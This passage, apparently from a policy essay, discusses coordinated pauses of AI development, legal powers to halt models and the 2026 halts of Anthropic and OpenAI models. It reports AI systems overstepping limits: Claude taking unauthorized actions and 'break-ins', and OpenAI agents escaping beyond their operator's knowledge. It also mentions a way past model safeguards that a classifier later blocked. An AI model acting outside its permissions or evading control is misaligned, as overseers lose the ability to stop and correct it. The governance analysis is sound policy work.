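2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, pauses work on similar models and their release, restricts access to any already in use, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause their own similar work.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards, perhaps with outside help.
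5. Developers resume only after reaching a safety threshold.

In the weakest version, pausing is voluntary and each company decides when to resume. In a stronger one, the companies sign a contract, decide together when to resume, and pay a penalty if they break the agreement. They could instead appoint a shared auditor, who would test all their models and give permission to restart. Or a law could require the pause and let a regulator decide when to resume. Alaga and Schuett think the shared auditor is especially promising, because it would be more reliable than goodwill and easier to arrange than a new law.

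The halts of 2026 were closest to the voluntary version, and no agreement required other companies to join them. OpenAI's disclosure in July still partly accomplished the third step, because it prompted the investigation in which Anthropic found its own break-ins. That is a good reason to require companies to notify one another even if they can't agree on a joint pause.

In a survey of 51 experts cited by Alaga and Schuett, 93% thought that developers should pause after detecting "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". But Alaga and Schuett set no threshold for "sufficiently" and don't define a "similar" model, so a competitor could agree to their scheme and then argue that its own model was different enough to continue.

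Competition also gives companies reasons to stay out of the agreement or to cheat. A single developer outside it could cause the harm that the others had paused to prevent. A member could decide that it would rather pay the penalty than lose its lead. If several auditors ran different tests, a company that was behind might want to trigger a pause so it could catch up.

Antitrust law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel even if their purpose is safety. Alaga and Schuett expect separate agreements between each company and a third party to avoid the problem, but they acknowledge that they are not antitrust experts. They also note that other industries have received exemptions on matters of public importance. A government exemption would give companies more certainty than a lawyer's opinion, provided it covered only the pause and not,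 for example, price agreements.

Even a lawful agreement would need a way to check that everyone had stopped. Anthropic paused some training after the July incidents, but outsiders learned of this only on 31 August, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI resumed on 1 October but didn't announce it until 23 October, so a competitor that had promised to stay paused until OpenAI restarted could have waited three weeks longer than necessary.

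Governments do not necessarily have better information. When OpenAI delayed Astra, it told the US administration voluntarily, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Alaga and Schuett suggest protected channels for whistleblowers, or a third party with the right to read documents, interview staff and attend meetings. An auditor with direct access to the models could check more, but would still need to know where all of them were running.

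### The legal power to halt

The US government forced a halt in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards against dangerous requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. A small group of organisations could use Mythos 5, the same model with some of these safeguards lifted. Perez recounts that the Commerce Department used export controls three days later to bar foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

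Officials pointed to a way past the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company trained a classifier, a program that screens requests or answers, to block the method, and the government let access return in stages. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

An outside authority with real power imposed this halt, and the restart depended on fixing a specific fault. But Anthropic could not have read the criterion for stopping beforehand, and the government never published the order or identified its exact legal basis. OpenAI also delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, under protest. That delay rested on voluntary agreements, and an executive order signed in early June had expressly stated that it did not authorise mandatory approval of new models.

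Perez looked for stopping powers in 40 laws and other AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding duties to stop a system. None fully specified how different parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve or when the system may run again. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires a "stop" button or a similar procedure for high-risk systems. Perez argues that provisions like this rarely specify who may use the button and on what grounds, or who is responsible if nobody acts in time.

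To find out how often people stop harmful AI systems, Perez had two language models from different companies separately code about 1,400 incidents, using a protocol fixed in advance. Of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis, about 80% involved no stop. Where someone could have stopped the system but didn't, the missing element in cases of informational, economic and societal harm was mostly legal authority or an institution able to act. In cases involving physical harm or AI agents, it was mostly the technical means.

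The 80% figure does not measure how often attempts to stop AI fail, because a stop that prevents all harm may leave no incident to record, and nobody may have tried to stop the AI in some of the incidents without a stop. Two language models can also agree because they make the same mistake. The finding about what was missing is more useful for designing rules, although it depends on the models' judgement of what people could have done.

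People may fail to stop a system even when they have the authority and the means. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man's clothing caught in an escalator and tightened around his throat. Riders passed a marked stop button for more than twenty minutes, and he later died. Anyone there could have pressed it, but it was nobody's job. Launch teams avoid this by polling a named person for each part of the rocket.

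Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain a way to stop an AI agent at every place where someone could halt it, because an agent stopped on one company's computers may still be running on another's. Authorities would also have emergency powers over the infrastructure agents run on, and supervisors and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence. In the Hugging Face case, the right to evidence would have mattered most, because OpenAI already had the authority and the means to stop its agents but did not know they had escaped.
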